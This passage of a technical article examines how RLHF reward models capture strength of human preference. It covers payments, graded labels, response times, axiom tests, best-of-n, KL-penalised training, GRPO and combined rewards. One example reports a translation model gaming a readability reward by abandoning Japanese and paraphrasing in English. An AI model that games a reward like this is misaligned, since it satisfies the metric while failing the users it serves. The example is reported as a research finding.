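In a better test, labellers chose between two models that differed on only three prompts, and also gave labels and payments for the individual prompts. If training must put more weight on one of the two models, and each model gives a fixed answer to each prompt, training on labels favours the model that wins on more prompts, and training on payments favours the one with the larger total. The model favoured by payments was the one the labeller preferred in 90.27 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.29 percent for labels.

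The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The labellers agreed with the payments in 32 of these, agreed with the labels in 4, and were indifferent in 12. So the payments contained some information about strength of preference that the labels lacked, but they need not have been proportional to it. The methods disagree only when one payment is larger than the other two together, and its square is then also larger than the sum of their squares. The picks in all 48 cases would therefore have been the same if $5 had counted for 25 times as much as $1. Whitfill and Slocum also say they piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results, which may have inflated the difference.

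They then trained a chatbot on the full dataset. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, judged whether the better answer in each held-out pair was better in substance or in style.

| Measure | Trained on labels | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked held-out pairs as the labeller did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
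| The same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Won against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on payments moved the model's successes from style to substance, as intended. But neither model did much better than chance overall, and both did worse than chance on substance and lost almost every comparison with GPT-4. The results also depend heavily on a setting that controls how far training may move the model from its starting point. At one other value, the model trained on payments ranked 65 percent of pairs correctly and the model trained on labels ranked 50 percent correctly. At another, both ranked 34 percent correctly.

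In a simulation, an existing reward model supplied exact score differences in place of payments, and the method produced answers with a 50 percent higher average reward than training on labels did. Accurate reports of strength would therefore be valuable, but the simulation provides no evidence that people can give them.

### Grades of preference

For many datasets, labellers choose a grade such as "slightly better" or "significantly better" instead of a number. The developer then has to assign a number to each grade.

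*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of doing this. The developers of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, subtracted a margin from the score difference before computing the loss, so a higher grade called for a larger difference. Other developers turn each grade into the share of people who would prefer the answer, as Liu and colleagues suggest doing in the labelling instructions. The table compares the margins the Llama 2 developers tried with one possible set of shares.

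| Grade | Margin | Share | Score difference that fits the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 95% | 2.94 |
| Better | 2 | 85% | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 75% | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | 65% | 0.62 |

The margins are evenly spaced, but in the last column the step from "better" to "significantly better" is about twice as large as the step from "slightly better" to "better". The labellers' grades give no reason to prefer one spacing over the other.

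The third method, which researchers used with the HelpSteer2 dataset, multiplies the loss on each label by 3, 2 or 1 according to its grade, so a preference with the highest grade counts as if three people had expressed it. Suppose 88 labellers prefer A and all give the highest grade, while 12 prefer B and all give the lowest. The weighting raises the best score difference from 1.99 to 3.09, as if 264 people had preferred A.

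The developers of Llama 3 also collected four grades. Liu and colleagues report that the developers treated the top two as the same and discarded pairs given either of the other two grades.

Afsharrad and colleagues fit the boundaries between grades during training. Their model assumes that a labeller perceives the score difference with logistic noise and gives the grade whose interval contains the result. If the boundary between "slightly better" and "better" is at 2, the probability of a grade of "better" or higher is σ(d − 2), where d is the score difference. A pair with a difference of 2 gets such a grade half the time, and a pair with a difference of 3 gets one 73 percent of the time.

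They tested this on 448 pairs from HelpSteer2 with seven possible grades, from significantly worse to significantly better. The model predicted the exact grade for 29.7 percent of pairs and came within one grade for 72.5 percent. When they instead trained reward models in the three older ways and fitted the boundaries between grades afterwards, the best of these models predicted the exact grade for 16.1 percent. So grades contain information about strength that a network can learn, and the older methods lose much of it. The new method's advantage was less clear in predicting which answer people prefer. Its best version had the highest average score among six methods in 7 of 12 comparisons on two benchmarks.

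As in Bradley–Terry training, the distances depend on an assumption about noise, and the scores can grow without limit if the network fits every label. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large boundaries. One of their main conclusions is that the new model's errors are much less severe. When it ranked two benchmark answers wrongly, its score difference averaged 0.50, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But the two numbers are in different units, and the penalty limits only the new model's scores, so some of the improvement may be a change of scale.

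In another experiment, they moved every training label by one grade and trained again. Average accuracy on one benchmark stayed between 81 and 85 percent, compared with 84 percent for the original labels. Benchmark accuracy therefore depends little on correct grades. This helps developers whose labellers are careless, but it also means that good accuracy is no evidence that "better" and "slightly better" are the right distance apart.

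### Ranking the gains

A developer can avoid choosing numbers for the grades by using only the order of the gains. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* takes this approach from MACBETH, a decision analysis method that builds cardinal scales from people's qualitative comparisons of differences. Its experiments used judgements from language models, so they cannot show whether people can compare gains, but they do show that a model can learn the order of the gains without learning their sizes. The researchers trained two versions on different selections of comparisons and checked the score differences against gaps in the language models' original ratings. Both versions ranked the gaps about equally well, but the score differences in one were much further from proportional to the gaps. That version was also better at predicting which answer had the higher rating.

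Kaufmann and colleagues try to infer the order of the gains from evidence that labellers already provide. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. But response times are hard to compare between people, because a fast reader may make a close choice as quickly as a slow reader makes an easy one. ResponseRank therefore compares times only within groups, such as the pairs judged by one labeller, and uses only the order of those times.

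The method sorts the pairs in a group from the fastest decision to the slowest and adds an imaginary pair with a gain of zero at the end. It then treats the list as a series of picks in which the chance of picking a pair next is proportional to exp(d), where d is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. Suppose a group has two pairs with score differences of 2 and 1. The probability of the list that puts the larger difference first is

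e² / (e² + e + 1) × e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.49.

The list with the two pairs swapped has a probability of 0.22. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed lists as probable as possible. If a group has only one pair, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

Kaufmann and colleagues cite Suppes and Winet for the claim that, under reasonable assumptions, rankings of gains identify utility up to a linear transformation. But Suppes and Winet assumed a complete ranking of gains and a midpoint between every two alternatives. ResponseRank uses rankings within separate groups, and there may be no text whose utility is halfway between those of two others. The main experiment used MultiPref, a dataset with 5,323 prompts and 10,461 different answers, or about two answers per prompt. With so few answers, even a perfect ranking of all the gains would not determine their ratios, so the ratios depend on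 the exponential formula, much as they depend on the logistic curve in Bradley–Terry training.

Four people judged each pair in MultiPref. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models using three kinds of evidence about strength of preference and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that measures how well a reward model identifies good answers. Ranking pairs by how many of the four labellers agreed raised the score by 3.0 points over the Bradley–Terry baseline. Ranking them by stated strength, which labellers could give only as "slight" or "clear", raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Using response time gave a lower score than the baseline. Labellers also had to record categories and reasons for their preferences, which may have obscured any link between response time and strength.

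The most useful evidence was therefore agreement among four people, which is a choice frequency rather than a report of strength. All four would probably choose both the corrected spelling and the corrected medical advice, so their agreement would not show which preference was stronger. Agreement may help simply because it shows which labels are reliable. A control experiment also suggests caution in treating better predictions as evidence that a model measures strength. When the researchers ranked the pairs at random, the reward model still beat the baseline on held-out pairs from MultiPref, though not on RewardBench 2. They think the ranking loss discourages the network from fitting its training data too closely.

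Since accuracy is a poor guide to distances, Kaufmann and colleagues propose a separate measure, the Pearson distance correlation. It correlates absolute differences in true utility with absolute differences in learned score across many pairs of items. The result is 1 if the learned distances are perfect and 0 if they are unrelated to the true ones. Positive affine maps do not change it, and a model can get a high value even if it ranks some pairs in the wrong order.

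Score differences can correlate highly with utility differences even when the ratio between two score differences is far off. Suppose the true utilities of A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0, and the learned scores are 10, 1 and 0. The correlation between score differences and utility differences over the three pairs is 0.91. But the gain from B to A is 9 times the gain from C to B in the scores, and only twice the gain in true utility.

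In simulations with known utilities and artificial response times, ResponseRank had a higher distance correlation than Bradley–Terry training. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets generally have no true utilities to compare with. To make that comparison, someone would first have to measure the labellers' strengths of preference by a method already known to be sound.

### Do the reports obey the axioms?

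We can test reports of strength without knowing the true utilities by checking whether the reports are consistent with each other. The first test is crossover, in the extended form that Debreu required of choice rates. If A over B is a larger gain than C over D, then A over C must also be a larger gain than B over D. The second test is whether the reported gaps add up, so that the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C equals the gap between A and C. Payments of $1 and $1 for the two smaller gaps and $1.40 for the whole gap fail this test. Failing crossover is more serious, because no scores can then reproduce even the order of the gains. If the gaps only fail to add up, we just cannot use the reports as amounts.

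The first test is demanding only if it uses enough answers. Gerasimou (2020), in *Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations*, counted the possible rankings of gains without ties. In each ranking, reversing two gains had to reverse their order, and a gain had to be larger than any gain it contains. For four answers in a given order of preference, there are 16 such rankings, and scores can reproduce 10 of them. For five answers, scores can reproduce 114 of 768. Someone who picked one of these rankings at random would pass 62 percent of the time with four answers but only 15 percent with five.

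In *Beyond choice*, Butler, Isoni and colleagues (2014) asked 138 people which of two lotteries they preferred and how strongly. Participants dragged a slider from the centre towards the lottery they preferred, and the wording changed from "slightly better" to "very much better" as they moved it further. The researchers sorted the slider positions into four grades on each side.

The reports did respond to the size of the gain. In one comparison, people graded how strongly they preferred a 15 percent chance of £16 to a 15 percent chance of £15, and separately how strongly they preferred a 15 percent chance of £25 to the same £15 lottery. Of 68 people, 35 reported a stronger preference for the £25 lottery than for the £16 one, 32 gave both the same grade, and one gave the £25 lottery a lower grade. Seven similar comparisons also showed a significant effect in the same direction.

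However, 12 of the 68 called the £16 lottery "very much better" than the £15 one. Butler and colleagues suspect that some people reported how sure they were of their choice instead of how much better the lottery was. A labeller could make the same mistake when one response has an obvious spelling error. In later studies, an introductory example that explained the distinction seemed to help.

People also gave inconsistent rankings of gains. Half of the participants compared two bets against various sure amounts. The long shot gave a 25 percent chance of £40, and the safer bet gave a 90 percent chance of £10. The table shows the average strength of preference on a scale from 1 (strongly for the sure amount) to 8 (strongly for the bet).

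| Sure amount | Long shot | Safer bet |
|---|---|---|
| £8 | 4.02 | 3.69 |
| £4 | 4.77 | 5.60 |

If the reports followed differences in utility, the same bet would rank higher in both rows, because both comparisons in a row involve the same sure amount. Consistency (A1) and the extended form of crossover both require this. The shift was widespread, although averages can reverse even when few individuals do. When the sure amount fell from £8 to £4, the reports of 52 of 69 people moved towards the safer bet, and those of only 10 moved towards the long shot.

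Butler and colleagues connect this pattern to similarity. A 90 percent chance of £10 resembles a sure amount, so people notice clearly when the sure amount changes. A bet with a small chance of winning is harder to compare with a sure amount, so their reported strength of preference changes less. The He–Natenzon model describes the same problem for choice frequencies, and asking people directly how strong their preferences were did not remove it.

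The reports also did not match the utility scale that expected utility theory would derive from lotteries. In one pair of lotteries, the first gave an even chance of £25 or £12, and the second gave a 60 percent chance of £25. In another pair, the first gave an even chance of £12 or nothing, and the second gave a 10 percent chance of £25. With u(£0) set to 0, the first, safer lottery in each pair is better by 0.5u(£12) − 0.1u(£25), so the preference should be equally strong in both pairs. On the same kind of scale, where 1 now means that the safer lottery is very much better and 4 that it is slightly better, the average report was 2.3 for the first pair and 3.6, a weaker preference, for the second.

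Even a person's reports on the same pair were unstable. For pairs where one lottery was plainly better, participants' second grades differed from their first by about 0.5 to 1.3 grades on average. Averaging repeated reports reduces this noise, but the exact ties that the measurable utility theorem relies on would be hard to find.

Economists have tested whether the amounts people would pay for the parts of a public good add up to the amount they would pay for the whole. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, split a package of water-quality improvements into four successive parts. When they asked people about one part, they told them that the earlier parts were already in place. The estimated payments for the four parts added up to about three times the estimated payment for the whole package.

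Whitehead (2017) blamed irregularities in the data and re-estimated the payments with other standard methods. In two of three estimates, the sum of the parts was not significantly different from the whole. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2020) answered in *Reply to Whitehead* that his results depended on mistakes, and that adding up fails in all his valid models once these are corrected. In one case he had added the median payments for the parts and got $359, but the median of the summed payments was $4,904. They also found that people's limited incomes explain too little of the gap for the payments to pass the test. The reply is convincing about the medians, since a sum of medians is generally not the median of a sum. But surveys about rivers ask people to value something unfamiliar, so payments for chatbot answers might be more consistent.

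Training on payments would not reveal such a failure by itself, because score differences always add up. Suppose people pay $1 for A over B, $1 for B over C and $1.40 for A over C. The squared loss is smallest when A, B and C score 1.6, 0.8 and 0. The score differences are then 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6, which match none of the payments, but a developer who looked only at the scores would not see the inconsistency.

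A small study could run both tests on texts. Each labeller would see five answers to each of, say, twenty prompts and state a payment for every pair of answers to the same prompt, which takes 200 judgements. Repeating some of the pairs on another day would show how much of the inconsistency is noise. If the payments failed to add up but their order passed the crossover test, a developer could discard the amounts and train on the ranking of gains.

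## Which uses of a reward model need the distances to be right?

Some uses of a reward model need only the order of the answers. Many reward functions usually fit the same data, and Skalse and colleagues suggest checking whether a use gives the same result with all of them. If it does, it doesn't matter which one training finds. For each use, we can therefore ask which changes to the scores leave the result unchanged.

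### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Any increasing transformation g of the scores leaves this choice unchanged, because g(r(x, A)) is greater than g(r(x, B)) exactly when r(x, A) is greater than r(x, B). The transformation can differ from prompt to prompt, since best-of-n sampling only compares answers to the same prompt.

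Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with equal probability, and they rank in that order. If best-of-n sampling draws two answers and keeps the higher-scoring one, the user gets A unless both draws miss it, so A's probability is 1 − (2/3)², or 5/9. B's is 3/9 and C's is 1/9. These probabilities are the same whether the scores are 3, 1 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) derive the general formula in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*. It uses an answer's score only to determine what share of the model's answers score lower. They then train a language model to imitate best-of-n sampling, so training can also rely on order alone.

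In ordinary best-of-n sampling, only a wrong ranking of the answers does harm. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a variant that also depends on the distances between scores, because it picks one of the n answers at random, with each answer's probability rising exponentially with its score.

### Training with a penalty for change

RLHF usually raises the average score of a model's answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y and π(y) for the trained model's. For a single prompt, training maximises

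Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π₀, which is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. Its weight β, unrelated to the β in the Bradley–Terry formula, sets the price of moving. To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for r(y), the quantity to maximise becomes

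β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y)).

The first term does not depend on π, and the sum is the KL divergence of π from π*, so the maximum is at π = π*. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and then normalises.

The table applies this to three equally likely answers and compares the result with best-of-two sampling.

| Scores of A, B, C | β | Best of two | Penalised training |
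|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 56%, 33%, 11% | 84%, 11%, 4% |
| 4, 1, 0 | 1 | 56%, 33%, 11% | 94%, 5%, 2% |
| 8, 6, 5 | 1 | 56%, 33%, 11% | 84%, 11%, 4% |
| 6, 2, 0 | 2 | 56%, 33%, 11% | 84%, 11%, 4% |

Adding 5 to every score multiplies every exp(r/β) by the same factor, which normalising removes, so the arbitrary constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves for each prompt is harmless. Doubling both the scores and β also changes nothing. But if A, B and C score 3, 1, 0 and β is 1, no choice of β makes the scores 4, 1, 0 equivalent. β would have to stay at 1 to keep the odds of B over C the same, but rise to 1.5 to keep the odds of A over B the same.

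Penalised training therefore needs a cardinal scale, specifically the one that comes from lotteries, because it averages scores over the answers a model might give. If a labeller's attitude to risk makes that scale differ from strength of preference, the scores should follow the lottery scale.

If the distances among good answers are too large, training changes the model a lot for negligible gains. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes two answers, one that people prefer to a good reference answer 99 percent of the time and another that they prefer to it 99.9 percent of the time. The answers' Bradley–Terry scores differ by 2.3, so with β at 1, training multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 10, although a person would hardly notice the difference between the two answers. The paper concludes that "Bradley-Terry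 rewards don't automatically correspond to utilities".

The researchers replaced each score with log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref is the score of the reference answer. This function is nearly straight far below the reference and nearly flat far above it. In the example, it reduces the factor of 10 to 1.01. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. At every distance from the starting model, training on the transformed scores gave better answers than training on the raw ones. One of their two tests favours the method because it counted an answer as a win if it beat that same percentile. The other test, in which a separate language model compared answers directly, gave the same result.

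The transformation did worse than the raw scores when the reference was zero for every prompt. A curved transformation makes the constant for each prompt matter again, because the constant determines which scores fall on the flat part of the curve. So two sets of scores that rank the answers to every prompt identically can train noticeably different models. Nobody measured strength of preference in these experiments, so we don't know whether the transformed distances are closer to it.

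Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured how a language model responds to changes in score differences. They retrained a reward model to give more or less credit for features such as headers and lists, then continued training a small language model on each version. Before this training, they calculated each feature's covariance with the change in score among answers to the same prompt. This covariance depends on the sizes of the score changes as well as their order. It correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecasts agreed across starting models, and explained 82 percent of the response in formatting and length after 200 training steps.

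The language model moved only about a fifth to a quarter as far as the formula for π* implies. In a longer experiment, reducing β to a quarter of its value should have quadrupled the model's eventual response to a change in score, but the response less than doubled. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the training process contains a hidden extra penalty. If so, doubling both the scores and β would not leave the trained model exactly the same.

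Distances also affect the speed of training. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a language model learns slowly when the reward model gives its initial answers similar scores, even if the ranking is perfect.

### Units that vary between prompts

A reward model can have the right ratios of distances within every prompt but the wrong unit on one prompt, so that the differences there are twice as large as they should be. Because the optimum depends only on r/β, this has the same effect on that prompt as halving β. If the prompt has two answers that are equally likely before training, their true difference is 1 and β is 1, the better answer should end up with a probability of 73 percent but gets 88 percent.

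A wrong unit does more damage when a model can't improve on both of two prompts. With the labeller who often missed dangerous medical advice, correcting that advice raised the score by 2.2, and correcting a spelling error raised it by 3.5. If the model can learn only one of these corrections, the average score rises more if it learns to correct the spelling. Whitfill and Slocum found that training does make trade-offs between prompts. They tracked 100 held-out examples during a DPO run, and the loss ended higher than it started for 27 percent of them, although the total loss fell. Their impossibility theorem implies that ordinary labels aren't always enough to make such trade-offs correctly.

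Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, rescales the scores separately for each prompt. It samples a group of answers, subtracts their average score and divides by their standard deviation. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become 1.34, −0.27 and −1.07, and so do scores of 0.03, 0.01 and 0. The division corrects the scale where it was wrong for a prompt, but it also removes real differences in scale between prompts, so answers that differ only in wording get as much weight as answers that differ by a dangerous error. When rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong, GRPO gives more weight to very easy and very hard prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that a small improvement has a weight of about 4.6 on a prompt the model solves 5 or 95 percent of the time, compared with 2 on one it solves half the time.

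The effect of this division depends on the kind of reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that with a Bradley–Terry-style reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers. When scores are close together, their differences may be mostly noise, which the division magnifies. With accurate right-or-wrong rewards, removing the division made little difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found a similar result on school mathematics problems. Removing both the division and an adjustment for answer length changed accuracy from 52.6 percent to 52.9 percent in one run and 54.4 percent in another, a gain no larger than the variation between runs.

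Developers can also vary the unit deliberately. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) prove that training a model to succeed in at least one of k attempts at a problem is equivalent to ordinary penalised training with the reward for success multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the success rate at the optimum. For four attempts, the multiplier is 2.9 when the success rate is 10 percent and 0.004 when it is 90 percent. These units serve the developer's goal and need not reflect how much anyone cares about either problem.

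Comparing the scores themselves between prompts requires a common zero as well as a common unit. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) selects low-scoring prompts for training, on the grounds that the model has more to learn from them. Scores are distributed differently in different subject areas, so the method first normalises them within each area. Otherwise it might select prompts whose scores are low only because of an arbitrary constant. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training a language model, warns against ranking three preference datasets by average score for the same reason.

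### Adding up several rewards

Developers often add the scores of several reward models, for instance one for helpfulness and one for safety. Suppose answer A scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and answer B scores 1 for each. A has the higher total, 3 to 2. If we multiply all the safety scores by three, B has the higher total, 4 to 3, although neither model's ranking has changed. Best-of-n sampling on a total therefore needs the distances to be right too. It also needs an exchange rate between the two models' scores, which two separate cardinal scales do not supply.

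Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) give an example of a bad exchange rate between two scores in *MO-GRPO*. They trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, using a reward that added an accuracy score to a readability score. Under GRPO, the score that varies more among the sampled answers tends to dominate the total, and here that was readability. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one example, it paraphrased the text in simple English and scored 0.99 for readability.

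Their remedy is to divide each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding.

| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the starting model's translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Each reward divided separately | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The result no longer depends on the units of the two rewards, but the method treats one standard deviation of accuracy as equal to one standard deviation of readability. If all the sampled translations are about equally accurate, tiny differences in accuracy count as much as large differences in readability.

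*GDPO* (2026) also normalises each reward before adding them, to preserve distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose there are two rewards and each is either 0 or 1. GRPO gives a pair of answers with totals of 0 and 1 the same adjusted values as a pair with totals of 0 and 2, although the better answer in the second pair meets both goals.

The shape of each scale matters as well. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare an answer that beats a reference 90 percent of the time on each of two properties with one that does so 45 percent of the time on the first and 99 percent on the second. Each answer's two Bradley–Terry scores add up to 4.39, so training on the total rewards the answers equally. After the log σ transformation, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good on both properties, if those judgements are independent. That probability is 81 percent for the balanced answer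 and 45 percent for the other. In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed sum did better in both training and best-of-n sampling.

### Score differences as targets

Some methods use score differences directly as targets for the language model. Whitfill and Slocum mention two, offset DPO and REBEL, and object that both get strength of preference from a reward model trained on ordinary labels. Such a target can't contain more information about strength than the reward model does.

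REBEL fits the language model by regression. For answers A and B to the same prompt, we can write the error as

(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) − (r(A) − r(B)))².

If this is zero for every pair, training has multiplied the odds of A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β), so the result is π* again. Regression therefore tolerates the same changes of scale as penalised training. But when the network can't fit every pair, the largest differences dominate the loss. A 10% error on a difference of 10 adds a hundred times as much to the loss as a 10% error on a difference of 1, so prompts with inflated units get the closest fit.

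Offset DPO instead requires the language model to favour the better answer by a margin that grows with the score difference. The loss on a pair is −log σ(d − m), where d is the language model's own score difference and m is the margin. Suppose the margins equal the reward model's differences, 2.2 for the medical correction and 3.5 for the spelling correction, and d has reached 2.2 for both. The loss is then 0.69 for the medical pair and 1.54 for the spelling pair, and the gradient that increases d is about 1.6 times as large for the spelling pair. Ordinary DPO would give both pairs the same gradient, so a margin based on badly scaled scores can be worse than no margin.

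### Judging a score by the model it produces

A developer can reply that a score is only a training signal and doesn't have to measure anything, as long as training on it produces a better model.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model's scores can be a poor measure of strength of preference. When the prompt asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019, a leading reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, although both answers are correct. It gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer, −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

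Their method groups answers whose scores are probably too close to matter and replaces the scores with whole numbers that rank the groups. They compared it with raw scores in 24 cases, which combined four reward models, three benchmarks and two penalty strengths. The whole numbers did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 cases and worse by that much in none. In one case the average fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because a training run failed, but the three runs varied too much for the difference to count. The equal spacing of the groups is arbitrary, yet it was usually at least as useful as the original distances.

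A reward model's usefulness also depends on the language model it trains. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 17 reward models in reinforcement learning. Their accuracy on the benchmark predicted the results of best-of-n sampling well, but reinforcement learning gave much worse results when the reward model came from a different model family than the language model or had been trained on different prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that different starting models can need different reward models. The strength of people's preferences doesn't depend on the starting model, so being a good training signal is separate from being a good measure of preference.

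The defence is reasonable, but it depends on evaluating the trained model carefully. Early results can be misleading. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked their edited reward models by how far the scores exceeded the ratings from stronger reward models, the ranking after 30 steps was almost the reverse of the ranking after 200. A single measure can also miss other damage. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens of an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

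A more basic limitation of win rates is that they count every win equally. Suppose a new model improves the wording of nine answers but puts a dangerous error in the tenth. It beats the old model 90 percent of the time. To reject it, the evaluator has to judge that the error outweighs the nine improvements together, which is a judgement about strength of preference.
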